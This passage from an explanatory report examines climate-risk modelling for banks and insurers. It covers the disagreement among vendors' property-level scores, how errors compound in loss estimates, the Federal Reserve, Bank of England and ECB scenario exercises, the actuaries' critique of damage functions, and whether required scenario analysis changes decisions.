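With full insurance the bank loses nothing, because the house still sells for more than the loan. Without insurance, a fourfold rise in the damage ratio between the second row and the last raises the expected loss about fiftyfold, because more damage makes the borrower more likely to default and also lowers the price the bank can get for the house. Two modellers whose damage estimates differ moderately can therefore produce very different estimates of the credit loss.

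### What climate models can and cannot resolve

In 2021 the accounting researcher Tanya Fiedler of the University of Sydney, the climate scientist Andy Pitman and four colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that businesses were using climate models for purposes the models can't serve. In a summary published by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, they describe projections of average temperature over large parts of a continent as robust and valuable, but say that projections of extremes at a much finer scale, particularly extreme rainfall, have "negligible value in assessing business risk". They think it is unlikely that anyone can tell a business how the 1-in-100-year event will change at one location.

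Extreme events are rare, so even a long simulation contains few of them. They also depend heavily on natural swings in the climate, which models don't always reproduce well, and on physical processes too small for a coarse grid to capture. Faster computers may help, but the researchers cite evidence that a finer grid does not by itself make simulated extremes more realistic.

Downscaling adds local detail but doesn't correct the storms in the global model, and it introduces its own errors. Flood models, for example, need maps of ground elevation. Steinberg (2026) notes in *Why Vendors Disagree*, a study for a network of large investors, that even some leading elevation maps can be wrong by up to a metre vertically. An error that large can change whether a model shows water staying in the street or ruining the ground floor, so a flood map with a very fine grid can still be falsely precise.

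OMFIF's *Rethinking climate risk in financial modelling* cites a 2020 review that found no consensus on whether carbon emissions have affected the frequency or intensity of hurricanes in the North Atlantic. Some studies suggest that fewer hurricanes will reach land, while others suggest more will. A bank that models a hurricane in 2050 has to choose between these views or buy a model built on one of them.

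Fiedler and her colleagues think that careful, tailored work with climate models can help a firm estimate some specific risks and find out how sensitive its business is to a range of futures. But they object to generic products and the secrecy around them. Fiedler says in University of Sydney's *Why businesses need the climate equivalent of a weather service* (2021) that the methods are sometimes commercially confidential, so "the market is unable to form a view". One of her co-authors says in BloombergQuint's *Companies Are Rushing to Pinpoint Climate Risks, But It's Often Impossible* that even the developers of the climate models often can't tell whether analysts are using them correctly.

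In the long term, the group wants a public climate service that works like weather forecasting, which it expects to take a decade or two to build. Banks are already writing mortgages that will last longer than that, so they need other methods in the meantime. *Acute climate risks in the financial system* (2022) recommends catastrophe models and storylines, which are detailed accounts of single plausible events. It warns against starting from a global average temperature and working down, because that average is a poor guide to how extremes will change in a particular city. It also says analysts must carry the uncertainty in the climate projections through to the final estimate of risk.

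### One property, many answers

Most banks buy scores or damage estimates from specialist vendors rather than building these models themselves. Researchers can therefore test the numbers by sending several vendors the same addresses and comparing the results.

CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, tried to compare firms' risk estimates in 2024, but seven companies declined or did not respond, according to Insurance Journal's *Clashing Risk Predictions Cast Doubt on Black Box Climate Models* (2024). CarbonPlan compared the remaining two, Jupiter and XDI, and found "only minimal consistency" among the locations they rated as higher risk.

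Some of that inconsistency arose because the two companies measured different things. XDI scored the share of a property's value at risk, while Jupiter scored hazards such as the depth of a 100-year flood. A bungalow and a tower block on the same flood plain would have the same flood depth but lose very different shares of their value. The companies also used high-emissions pathways from different generations of climate models.

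GARP's study removed much of this ambiguity. GARP asked 13 vendors to assess the same 100 properties in Britain, mainland Europe, the United States and Asia under RCP8.5, using common measures as far as possible. For a 200-year flood in 2030, the correlation between pairs of vendors' damage ratios ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, so some pairs largely agreed about which properties would suffer most while others barely agreed. Some properties were highly exposed in one vendor's assessment and not exposed in another's.

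Some of the disagreement came from simple mistakes. When GARP gave vendors the name of a well-known Boston store, one vendor placed it on a similarly named road in Atlanta, about 1,500 km from where the others put it. GARP itself left a minus sign out of a Scottish property's coordinates, which placed the property in the North Sea. Some vendors noticed the error, but others returned hazard estimates for the offshore location.

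Although GARP had specified a single scenario, the vendors also assumed different amounts of warming by 2100, from 3.2°C to 5.7°C. Vendors that assumed more warming did not consistently project worse floods, so GARP suspects that differences in modelling matter more than the warming assumed.

A few of the gaps are smaller than they look. Estimates of days above 35°C at a property in Hong Kong ranged from 0 to 192, but one vendor had entered zero to indicate that it did not consider the property exposed to heat. GARP also relied on a one-off questionnaire, without the long conversations a paying client would have with a vendor, and it calls its results indicative.

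Steinberg found even less agreement in a smaller sample. Seven vendors assessed three buildings, and no two named the same top two hazards. One vendor warned of wildfire at a Singapore warehouse in an industrial district with almost nothing to burn. Six of the vendors also assessed 11 points on a toll road near Paris for a 100-year flood around mid-century. All six expected flooding at one of the points, which is beside the river and just upstream of a flood-control structure. Across all 11 points, they agreed almost exactly as much as they would have by chance.

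The Paris test probably overstates the disagreement between vendors, because Steinberg counted any depth above zero as a flood. A vendor that projected two centimetres of water would seem to disagree completely with one that projected none. Still, an investor deciding whether to pay for a flood wall might find that one vendor's projections support building it and another's don't.

GARP's main flood comparison was for 2030, only five years after the study. Losses from common floods may be fairly easy to estimate over such a short period, but the vendors still disagree about the rare floods that banks and supervisors are more interested in. Some of the divergence therefore has little to do with the future climate, and better address data and common definitions could remove it.

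Steinberg argues that differences between vendors are valuable as long as their methods are sound, because they offer several views of an uncertain future. An investor who buys from several vendors gets that benefit, but a bank that buys from one sees only that vendor's figure. Four of GARP's 13 vendors also give their clients no measure of uncertainty.

Agreement among vendors would be weak evidence of accuracy, since several could share the same faulty inputs. Most of Steinberg's vendors rely on the same international set of climate models, often through ready-made downscaled data from NASA. The American Banker opinion article *Property-level climate risk scores are unreliable and harmful* argues that the scores have little demonstrable accuracy. To demonstrate accuracy, vendors would have to publish their estimates and compare them with the damage from later floods and storms.

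### How the errors multiply

Suppose a bank has £20 billion of mortgages and wants to know its loss from a severe flood. It multiplies four estimates: 10% of the loans are on flooded properties, 50% of those properties are uninsured, 25% of the uninsured borrowers default, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan.

£20,000 million × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = £100 million

Suppose each of the four percentages could be half or twice as large, which is a modest range compared with the differences between vendors. How uncertain is the £100 million?

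If the errors are independent, some inputs will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. Each of the four inputs is uncertain by one doubling. The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of four. The loss is then between £25 million and £400 million.

If the errors move together, all four inputs are too low or all four are too high, so the errors don't cancel. The four doublings multiply to a factor of 16, and the range runs from about £6 million to £1.6 billion.

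There are good reasons to fear the second case, in which the errors are linked. If an elevation map puts a district a metre too high, the bank will undercount the flooded houses and underestimate the damage to each, which lowers its estimates of both PD and LGD. If floods become more common than the bank expects, insurers may leave the area, leaving a larger share of houses uninsured than it assumed. Probably some of the errors are linked and others are not, and the true range lies between the two cases.

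In a large portfolio, some errors tend to cancel out. If a vendor misplaces houses at random, it will put some too close to the river and others too far away, so the bank's estimate of total losses may be about right even if many locations are wrong. But an unsuitable vulnerability curve skews the estimate for every house in the same direction, so adding more houses won't correct it.

### The Federal Reserve's pilot

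In 2023 the US Federal Reserve had six of the country's largest banks work through every step from local hazards to losses on their own loans. The banks were Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) reports the results.

The exercise had a physical part and a transition part. In the physical part, banks assumed that a disaster under 2050 climate conditions struck the properties behind their end-2022 loans within a year. Every bank modelled a severe hurricane in the Northeast, first as a 100-year event on a medium-emissions pathway, then as a 200-year event on the RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 pathway, and finally as the 200-year event again without any insurance. Each bank repeated these steps for a second disaster of its choice in another region. The banks chose hurricanes, floods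 or wildfires in the Southeast or Southwest.

In the transition part, banks estimated how their corporate and commercial property loans would perform from 2023 to 2032 under two NGFS scenarios, Current Policies and Net Zero 2050. Both parts used static balance sheets, so banks could not assume they would stop lending to a threatened borrower.

The table shows the main results for the most severe version of each disaster, and for the Net Zero 2050 scenario compared with the Current Policies scenario. The physical-risk results come from five of the six banks, because the sixth bank's methods were too different for its results to be combined with the rest.

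| Test | Loans | Rise in average PD (percentage points) | Share of loans with a PD change above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast hurricane, 200-year, no insurance | Commercial property | 0.4 | 1.4% |
| Northeast hurricane, 200-year, no insurance | Homes | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Disaster chosen by each bank, 200-year, no insurance | Commercial property | 2.6 | 9.2% |
| Disaster chosen by each bank, 200-year, no insurance | Homes | 1.1 | 4.3% |
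| Net Zero 2050 compared with Current Policies | Corporate | 0.3 | Nearly 2% |
| Net Zero 2050 compared with Current Policies | Commercial property | 1.0 | Not published |

The disasters that the banks chose themselves did more harm largely because most banks searched for the combination of hazard and region that would damage their properties most.

Banks also estimated LGD for each loan, but the Federal Reserve published no LGD results. It did not weight the PD averages by loan size either, so a small mortgage counts as much as a large one. Readers therefore cannot calculate a dollar loss from the published figures. This limits the figures' use, but it also avoids the worst kind of false precision, because there is no total loss to quote.

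The methods behind these averages varied a great deal. Some banks took a single hurricane from a vendor's catalogue, and others averaged several. Some changed the paths of historical storms to hit places where they had many loans. A few modelled only the flooding and added an allowance for wind. Banks also disagreed about whether a storm lowers the value of the land as well as the building. Including the land would put another £100,000 at risk in the invented example above.

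These choices led to some odd results. The 200-year hurricane changed the PD of 991 commercial property loans, fewer than the 1,154 affected by the milder 100-year storm. This is probably because the banks' 200-year storms took different paths, since storms that do similar total damage can hit quite different properties.

The best evidence of disagreement comes from companies that borrowed from more than one of the six banks. For more than 20% of the loans to these companies, the banks' estimates of how much the transition would raise the probability of default differed by over 1 percentage point, and for almost 6% they differed by over 5 points. The average effect on corporate loans was only about 0.3 points. The comparison is rough, because the 0.3 is an average over ten years and the differences are for each loan's worst year. Even so, for many borrowers the estimated probability of default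 depended more on which bank made the estimate than on which of the two scenarios it used.

### Mild scenarios and unusable results

Most of the banks did not regard the two transition scenarios as stressful. Both describe an orderly path, and they differ little over the first ten years. The carbon price rises steeply in Net Zero 2050, but the banks mostly used their existing credit models, which respond strongly to the general state of the economy, and the economy stays healthy in both scenarios. The exercise also began at the end of 2022, when credit quality was good and borrowers had plenty of equity in their properties, so the same shock could have done more harm in a recession.

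The exercise did not include a disorderly transition, so the small average effect is weak evidence of how banks would cope with one and does not show that transition risk is low.

The banks also found it hard to use the numbers afterwards. A bank normally controls a risk by setting a limit, such as a cap on lending to one industry. If the estimated effect of a scenario on that industry could be several times larger or smaller, it is unclear where to set the limit.

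The banks also could not check the models properly, because they lacked historical data to test them against and vendors kept their methods private. Most banks said they had no time for full model validation, and they obtained waivers from their internal rules. Most also relied on historical relationships, such as the one between loan-to-value ratios and default, which some acknowledged as a weakness.

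### The British and European exercises

The Bank of England ran an earlier exercise, the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario, in 2021 and published the results in May 2022. It covered the largest British banks and insurers over 30 years, much longer than the American pilot, and also held balance sheets fixed. Governments acted early in the first of its three scenarios and late and abruptly in the second. In the third, they took no additional action, and warming reached 3.3°C by the end of the period. The Bank reported that climate risks would reduce firms' annual profits by around 10–15% on average. Banks' climate-related credit losses were about 30% higher with late action than with early action.

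The British exercise included an abrupt transition with a recession in its late-action scenario, which the American exercise did not. But the British exercise also held balance sheets fixed for 30 years, which is harder to defend than the ten years in the American one.

In its 2022 test, the ECB asked 41 banks to estimate their losses from three years of sharply rising carbon prices, a year of drought and heat, and a severe flood. The combined losses came to about €70 billion. The ECB said this significantly understated the risk, partly because the test covered only about a third of the banks' total exposures. Tripling the figure would not correct for this, because the loans left out may be more or less risky than those in the test.

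The results can't be used to rank American, British and European banks, because one authority published changes in probability of default, another a reduction in profits and the third a total loss, all for different scenarios and periods. The problems banks had were more similar. British banks relied heavily on outside vendors, many euro-area banks had to use proxies for their borrowers' emissions, and American banks did both.

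### The defence that these were learning exercises

Like most early climate exercises, these three were mainly for learning and did not directly set capital requirements. Supervisors did not claim to have measured the banks' future losses, and the Federal Reserve warned that the variety of methods made it hard to compare banks or add up their results.

This fairly answers the charge of false precision against the Federal Reserve, which published rough averages, described the disagreement between banks in detail and did not turn the estimates into a loss. It is a weaker answer for the ECB, because people will remember and repeat "€70 billion" without the qualifications.

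A weather forecaster improves by comparing yesterday's forecast with today's weather, but a bank that estimates losses from a 2050 hurricane gets no such feedback. Repeating the exercise may make the bank faster and its estimates more consistent without making them more accurate. The banks could mostly learn which records they lacked, which vendors they depended on and which assumptions changed their estimates.

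### Findings that survive the spread

Some of the exercises' findings hold even if the loss estimates are wrong. The clearest examples are gaps in the banks' own data. All six American banks had incomplete records of borrowers' insurance, especially for commercial property. Some had no data on flood cover outside the official high-risk zones and assumed that borrowers there had none. Most also lacked details of the buildings and used a vendor's national or regional defaults instead.

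The banks ran into the gaps in their insurance records when the climate scenario required them to produce a number. They already held some of the insurance information, but in forms they couldn't easily add up. In principle, a bank could have found these gaps without a scenario by checking its records.

The finding that results depend on insurance is also fairly reliable. In the 200-year disasters that banks chose themselves, removing insurance raised the share of commercial property loans whose probability of default rose by more than 5 percentage points from 4.8% to 9.2%. For home loans, the share increased from 2.4% to 4.3%. These comparisons are more reliable than the individual estimates because a bank that keeps everything else the same in both runs will make many of the same errors twice, and those errors partly cancel. Insurance made much less difference in the Northeast hurricane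 because the damage to many properties did not exceed the deductible, the part of a claim that the owner pays.

The complete loss of insurance is an extreme assumption, but a house that is insured when a bank lends against it may not be insured when it floods. A mortgage can run for decades, while American home insurers can change their terms every year, and some have already raised premiums sharply or left certain markets.

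Banks also found that the severity of the storm mattered more than the emissions pathway. The pathways and their physical risks only start to diverge meaningfully after 2050, so the dispute over RCP8.5 matters much less for a disaster in 2050 than for estimates of world output in 2100. A supervisor who wants a harsher test of this kind should choose a rarer storm.

The damage was very uneven. Most loans barely changed, and the risk came mainly from small groups of properties directly in the path of the disaster. This pattern is plausible whichever vendor is right, because floods and storms are local. It is much less certain which properties belong to those groups, and vendors disagree about this. GARP suggests screening sites with vendors' data first, then assessing the most valuable ones in person.

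## The actuaries' objection that the figures are too low

The average effects in the Federal Reserve's pilot were small, and some investors have published climate losses that look even smaller. A group of actuaries, the professionals who estimate what insurers and pension funds will owe decades from now, think such results are dangerously low. Trust, Joshi and colleagues (2023) made this case in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, a joint paper from the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the profession's British body.

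The actuaries support scenario analysis and credit supervisors for making firms do it, but they object that the models omit the worst effects of a hot world. They compare this to modelling the Titanic's collision with the iceberg while ruling out the possibility that the ship could sink.

### What the models leave out

In September 2022 the NGFS estimated that warming of 3.2°C would cost 18% of world output by 2100, or nearly 20% with cyclones and river floods included. The figure came from a damage function based on how higher temperatures had affected productivity in the past. It left out tipping points, sea-level rise, mass migration and conflict.

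Trust and colleagues describe one way these harms could combine. About two billion people depend on meltwater from the Himalayan ice for drinking and irrigation. Hundreds of millions of them also live on low-lying land that the sea may flood at high tide by 2050. If the ice disappears and the sea rises, many of these people may have to move. Regressions on past weather and growth cannot capture the cost, because nothing like it has happened yet.

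Supervisors had already conceded much of this. The NGFS had listed the main omissions, and in November 2022 it and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned that climate exercises might understate the risk. The actuaries worry that firms copy the official scenarios and "hide behind" them, and that the caveats don't reach the board.

Some of the omissions bias the figures upward instead. The NGFS figure did not fully account for adaptation, such as sea walls and new crops, which would cost money but reduce the damage. The paper points out that the models also leave out positive tipping points, where a clean technology becomes cheap enough to spread very fast.

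### Why a hot world can look harmless

Trust and colleagues collected climate results that large British investors had published. One investor expected to lose 0.2% a year from its returns in an orderly or disorderly transition, but only 0.1% a year in a hot house world. Over 40 years, these amount to losses of about 8% and 4% of the portfolio's value, respectively. Some of the other investors also projected their best results in the hottest scenario. The sample was small and informal, and every investor in it said its hot-house result probably understated physical risk.

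The figures are low partly because firms compare each scenario with an imaginary baseline that has neither warming nor an energy transition. A net-zero scenario therefore includes all the costs of the transition, while a hot-house scenario includes few of those costs and only the damage that the damage function covers. The actuaries would prefer to use a successful transition as the baseline, since a world with neither warming nor a transition is no longer possible.

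The time horizon also affects the figures, since most of these results stopped at 2050 or 2060. On one estimate, the damage function that the NGFS then used gave a loss of only 2% by 2050. This is only partly a modelling fault, because physical damage under high and low emissions should be fairly similar until about then. But share prices in 2050 will depend on the profits investors expect afterwards, so a portfolio could lose value well before the worst damage arrives.

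The paper's example of SSP5, the fossil-fuelled pathway in a standard set, is weaker. The paper criticises SSP5 for "predicting" the highest GDP of all, but modellers set GDP as an input to these pathways before they count any climate damage. In SSP5, they assume that rapid growth burns a lot of fuel and heats the planet, and they don't estimate how that heating would affect GDP.

### How other models reach a 65% loss

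Cambridge Econometrics, a consultancy, estimates that 4°C of warming would cut world output by 65% by 2100. Ortec Finance, which uses the same model, puts the loss from a failed transition at 73%. Neither estimate includes the tipping points that the NGFS left out.

The gap comes mostly from an old dispute about whether economies recover from a hot year (a level effect) or keep growing more slowly (a growth effect). The Cambridge model uses a damage function in which heat slows growth, so the losses accumulate. Trust and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which this function gives a loss of 63% by 2100, while the function that the NGFS then used gives 10%. Damage functions on both sides of the dispute leave out tipping points, so the 65% figure can't serve as an estimate of what the omitted harms would cost.

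*When Forecasts Meet Reality*, an IMF working paper by Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), has since tested some of the high estimates against actual growth. The researchers started from the IMF's five-year growth forecasts, which did not systematically account for the changing climate. For several periods between 2011 and 2019, they added the effect that each damage function implied for the weather that occurred, and checked whether this brought the forecast closer to actual growth.

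The best functions reduced the average error by up to 0.4 percentage points, or about 6%. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because IMF forecasts tend to be too high and a function that lowers them for most countries will usually improve them. The most severe functions implied that output per head should have shrunk in several countries where the record shows no contraction.

This is decent evidence that the most severe functions overstate near-term losses. It is weaker evidence about 2100, as the working paper acknowledges, because small reductions in growth could build up over decades. Data from the 2010s also can't show what would happen beyond a tipping point the world has not yet crossed.

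### Smooth paths and circular scenarios

Carbon Tracker objects that the NGFS assumes that damage rises smoothly with temperature, although other curves fit the data equally well and give much larger losses. Integrated assessment models also smooth changes over time. They typically calculate in steps of five years or more, so a crash and recovery within one step can disappear from the results.

Suppose two economies both end a five-year period 2% below where they would have been without climate change. One loses 0.4 percentage points a year, while the other falls 10% in its second year after a harvest failure and then mostly recovers. A model that reports every fifth year gives the same result for both. But a company with three months' cash might survive in the first economy and go bankrupt in the second, and its bank doesn't get the loan back when GDP recovers. The NGFS's short-term scenarios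 partly address this.

The economic models also make the results smoother. Trust and colleagues criticise general equilibrium models, in which people have perfect foresight and the economy settles into a long-run balance without upheaval. These models also treat banks only as go-betweens for savers and borrowers.

Leaving out finance creates a circular problem. A scenario assumes a certain amount of investment in coal mines, wind farms and power grids, but banks and investors then use the scenario to decide where to put their money, which changes that amount. If a hot-house scenario shows only mild losses, banks have little reason to stop lending to coal companies, and the hot house becomes more likely. If lenders take a net-zero scenario seriously, they may charge coal companies more interest, which speeds up the transition, but if they doubt that governments will act, they may charge wind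 farms more, which slows it down.

A single bank can usually ignore this feedback, because its lending is too small to alter the pathway. A supervisor who gives the same scenario to every large bank can't assume this about their combined lending. The feedback also makes the scenarios harder to check, because if investors see a frightening result and act to prevent it, nobody can use the actual outcome to tell whether the estimate was right.

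### What the Risk Alert asks of actuaries

On 6 June 2024 the IFoA took up part of this criticism in a Risk Alert, a notice to its members about an issue they should consider carefully. *Climate change scenario analysis* (2024) warns that anyone who uses the current published scenarios may underestimate climate risk, and that most of the widely available ones are not stress scenarios.

According to the alert, actuaries should understand the limits of the scenarios and explain them to whoever uses the results. They should work out where a scenario falls in the range of possible outcomes, for example whether it is a central estimate or an extreme one. They should also consider whether a realistic worst case would be worse than the standard scenarios, and say so if it would. When results are reported outside the actuary's own advice, the actuary should try to make sure the limitations are included.

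This is much milder than the 2023 paper. It does not recommend a loss figure or a damage function, and it is not mandatory, though it reminds members of mandatory professional standards. An actuary could follow it and still use the NGFS's numbers, as long as the client understood what those numbers left out.

The alert warns only about underestimation, though, and five months later the NGFS tripled its projected loss for 2050. The new damage function still contained no tipping points, and once the Kotz paper was retracted, no published evidence supported it. Actuaries then also had to consider that a standard figure might be too high.

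### The Exeter damage function

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, an attempt to replace the functions the actuaries had criticised. The researchers asked 68 climate scientists in 12 countries for their judgement, a method called expert elicitation. The scientists largely agreed that current functions understate the damage.

Much of their criticism concerns averages. Most damage functions start from global average temperature, but local heatwaves, floods and droughts do most of the harm. Down To Earth's *Climate risks far exceed what traditional economic models assume, new report warns* cites two of the report's cases. The Texas winter storm of 2021 cost an estimated $195 billion but barely affected the global average temperature. Hurricane Fiona struck Puerto Rico in 2022, before the island's power grid had recovered from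 two hurricanes in 2017. Such losses may not show up in GDP, because rebuilding counts as output.

Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises the report's proposed method. The researchers calibrate damage separately at 1.5°C, 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, so that the losses at 3°C don't simply follow from a curve fitted to milder warming. They add thresholds beyond which the economy collapses. They then combine several curve shapes, giving each a probability, because past disaster data can't show which shape is right. The resulting loss at 3°C is 44–88% of output.

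The report's advice is more cautious than that number. It tells supervisors to aim for a financial system that can survive destabilising outcomes rather than try to price climate risk precisely. It also asks scenario providers to stop presenting single best estimates. Carbon Tracker's *Key Resources* adds that they should publish their assumptions and state the level of warming at which their models may break down.

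Ranges are a clear improvement on single figures, but this one looks too narrow. Altiorem reports that the uncertainty at 3°C can be fourteenfold, yet the top of the proposed range is only twice the bottom. The range also leaves out most of the rival estimates. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, which builds its damage functions from models of physical impacts, puts the loss at 3°C at 10–12%. The paper notes that its coverage of impacts is incomplete, so the true loss could well be higher, but the proposed range starts at 44% and so excludes its estimate.

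The method probably explains some of the difference. *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* finds that expert elicitation gives the most pessimistic estimates of any method and econometric studies give the most optimistic. Climate scientists know far more than economists about whether an ice sheet will collapse, but the loss of GDP also depends on how quickly a port city would rebuild or move its trade elsewhere, and they have no special knowledge of that.

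The reports are also less independent than they look. Tim Lenton of Exeter, who studies tipping points, co-wrote the 2023 paper, which took its proposed damage curve from an analysis by Carbon Tracker, the co-publisher of the 2026 report. Lenton also wrote *Science-based damage functions for economists* with the economist Steve Keen, the curve's main advocate.

### An omission does not supply a number

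A model that leaves out a harm doesn't necessarily produce a loss figure that is too low, because it may exaggerate the harms it includes. The 2024 damage function may well have done this.

The older NGFS figure also had a safety margin built in. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* explains that the NGFS then used the 95th percentile of its damage function, a deliberately high setting, because the middle estimate seemed so modest. This probably explains much of the gap between the NGFS's 18% and the 10% in the comparison above. Trust and colleagues call the loss of nearly 20% a "conservative lower bound", but nobody has shown whether the margin was smaller or larger than the omitted harms. When the NGFS adopted the new function in November 2024, the estimated loss rose even though the NGFS and its switch to median assumptions removed the margin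 (NGFS, 2024).

Adding the missing harms means choosing a number for them. The 2023 version of the DICE model shows how this works, as *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* sets out. Its builders took a loss of 1.62% at 3°C from the published literature. They added 1% for tipping points and, on their own judgement, 0.5% for everything else they had missed:

1.62% + 1% + 0.5% = 3.12%

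At least one economic model therefore accounts for tipping points, and nearly half of its total is an allowance for things the underlying studies left out. The actuaries would say that 1% is absurdly small for the loss of an ice sheet. They may be right, but a critic who prefers 10% or 50% also needs evidence for that figure.

### Ruin at a chosen temperature

Trust and colleagues propose a way round the problem. Instead of adding up harms, a firm would pick a temperature at which the economy collapses completely, perhaps 4°C, 5°C or 6°C, and draw a curve from today's small losses to 100%. This resembles a reverse stress test. The paper uses a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

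D(T) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (T − m)))

Here m is the warming at which half of output is lost, and k sets how steep the curve is. The paper says that at 3°C output falls about 30% if ruin comes at 6°C, and about 80% if ruin comes at 4°C. The logistic curves in the table match these figures and count a 99% loss as ruin, because a logistic curve never reaches 100%. The quadratic is the earlier worked example of a damage function.

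| Warming | Quadratic | Ruin at 6°C | Ruin at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C (2023) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 2°C | 0.9% | 6.5% | 14% |
| 3°C | 2.0% | 30% | 80% |
| 4°C | 3.6% | 72% | 99% |

The two ruin curves are almost identical at 1.2°C, so present-day data can't distinguish them. At 3°C they differ by 50 percentage points, entirely because they use different temperatures for ruin. The paper acknowledges this and tells users to test several temperatures.

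A judgement like this can look like a finding once others repeat it. The 2023 paper concluded from its curves that half of GDP would be lost at some point between 2070 and 2090. Common Dreams (2026) repeats the warning of a halving of projected growth between 2070 and 2090 from another IFoA and Exeter report, published in January 2026, without mentioning that anyone chose a temperature.

The actuaries answer that solvency work has always set an insurer's capital by what could ruin it, not by the loss it expects. Rules typically require an insurer to be able to survive a loss so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. For that purpose, a rough estimate of a disaster is more useful than an exact estimate of a mild year, or as the paper puts it, "it is better to be roughly right than precisely wrong". The paper also argues that extreme warming is much more likely than the events insurers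 usually prepare for, citing an 18% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C.

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a best estimate before thinking about the worst case. But the 100% scenario has no probability attached, unlike a 1-in-200 loss. The 18% can't fill that gap, because it refers to warming that may take a very long time to arrive, while the insurer's 1-in-200 is a chance within a single year. The paper's claim that greenhouse gases have already doubled relies on a study that had not passed peer review.

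A total loss is also of little use for setting capital, since no insurer could hold enough to survive the end of the economy. The scenario is instead a reason to prevent the warming, and the paper concludes that there is a "compelling logic" for making net zero part of the legal duty of those who manage other people's money. That may be good advice, but it doesn't establish how much capital a firm needs.

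### Shared doubts, opposite conclusions

The actuaries and the people who call the figures inflated agree on several points. The Exeter researchers say that past data can't settle the shape of the damage curve, and Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute makes a similar argument. Both groups think firms and supervisors trust official scenarios too much, and neither would set a bank's capital by the NGFS's figure for 2050.

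One disagreement is about emissions. Trust and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the level of greenhouse gases was in line with RCP8.5, a pathway that climate modellers have since dropped as implausible. Roger Pielke expects 2–3°C of warming, which implies a smaller chance of ruin on almost any curve relating the two. His argument is stronger on emissions, though not on how strongly the climate may react to them.

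The critics trust the record of how economies have coped with heat so far, in which they see modest losses, while the actuaries trust climate scientists, who expect the future to be unlike the past. According to Common Dreams, Jesse Abrams, who led the Exeter report, told the *Guardian* that some models show a 10% loss at 3–4°C, while physical scientists say society "will cease to function as we know it".

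The two sides disagree most deeply about what to do when nobody can supply a reliable number. Suppose a precaution costs a bank £10 million and would save it £1 billion in a climate disaster. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. An actuary will say that the chance is plainly higher than that, or at least that no one can show it to be lower. A critic such as John Cochrane can reply that putting the chance above 1% is as much a guess as the damage function was, and that a supervisor allowed to act on unmeasured dangers could demand precautions against almost anything.

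Improving the damage function would not settle this dispute for either side. The actuaries' objection is strongest when a firm wants to know what could ruin it. The standard scenarios were not built to show the worst case, so a small loss in one of them is poor evidence that the firm is safe. The objection is much weaker when a bank is deciding how much more to charge for a mortgage near a river. The bank needs an estimate of the likely loss, and a range of 44–88% of world output is no more useful for that than the figure it replaces.

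## Does a required exercise change decisions or only produce reports?

Both the critics who call the figures inflated and the actuaries assume that somebody acts on those figures. If a bank would make the same loans whatever its scenario analysis showed, the accuracy of the damage function makes no difference to its lending. The compliance objection is that many firms are in this position.

### How an exercise becomes a ritual

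A hypothetical mid-sized insurer has to analyse climate scenarios for the first time. Its supervisor points it to the NGFS set, and the risk department uses the set unchanged because nobody will blame the firm for choosing the official scenarios. The department has no climate modellers, so it buys a vendor's model. The model shows the insurer's investments losing 3% of their value by 2050 in a hot house world, which looks harmless next to an ordinary bad year on the stock market. The board discusses the result for ten minutes and approves the report. The supervisor checks that the report covers every required scenario. The investment managers never see the report and keep buying the same bonds.

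Each person in this story took the easiest and safest option without cheating. A harmless result suited them all, because a worrying one would have meant more work and awkward questions. Trust and colleagues add that firms spend so much effort producing results that they have less time to analyse and understand them.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described this pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), which examines how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors can seldom judge the surgery or the teaching directly, so they check whether the organisation has a quality-control system and whether its records are in order. The organisation learns to produce good records, and the audit reassures outsiders even though nobody has learned much about the work itself.

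Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In decoupling, the organisation sets up a department to satisfy the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before. A bank might have a climate team, for example, whose reports the lending staff never read. In colonisation, the audit affects the organisation's main work, but people try to improve the measure instead of achieving its purpose. A bank might then refuse to finance a steelmaker that wants to replace its coal furnaces, because the steelmaker's current emissions would worsen the bank's figures.

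The theory perhaps explains too much, because it can fit whatever a bank does with its scenario results. If the bank ignores them, that is decoupling, and if it acts on them, a determined critic can call it colonisation. A firm that gets a harmless result may also be right to change nothing, if its business is safe. To show that an exercise is a ritual, a critic has to show that a worse result would have led to the same decision.

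### British pension schemes

British pension schemes are a good test case because the law has required the largest to analyse climate scenarios since October 2021. According to LCP's *TCFD for pension schemes*, the rules first covered master trusts, which serve many employers, and schemes with more than £5 billion, and later schemes with more than £1 billion. The trustees who run a scheme must publish a yearly report following a framework from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international industry group. They also decide how to divide the scheme's money between shares, bonds and other assets, so they could act on the results.

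In *Taking action on climate risk*, its consultation on the rules, the government was already telling schemes not to comply "in a box-ticking fashion". Richmond's *Climate regulations should focus on 'real-world impact', says LCP* reports that the consultancy LCP was still warning against a "tick-box" exercise when the regulator published its second review of schemes' reports.

Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser at the pension provider Cushon, wrote that few trustee boards had made significant changes to their asset allocation as a result of scenario analysis, which made it "an expensive exercise of little practical value". His remark is one of several endorsements printed at the front of the 2023 paper by Trust and colleagues, and it is an opinion rather than a finding about how many boards changed course.

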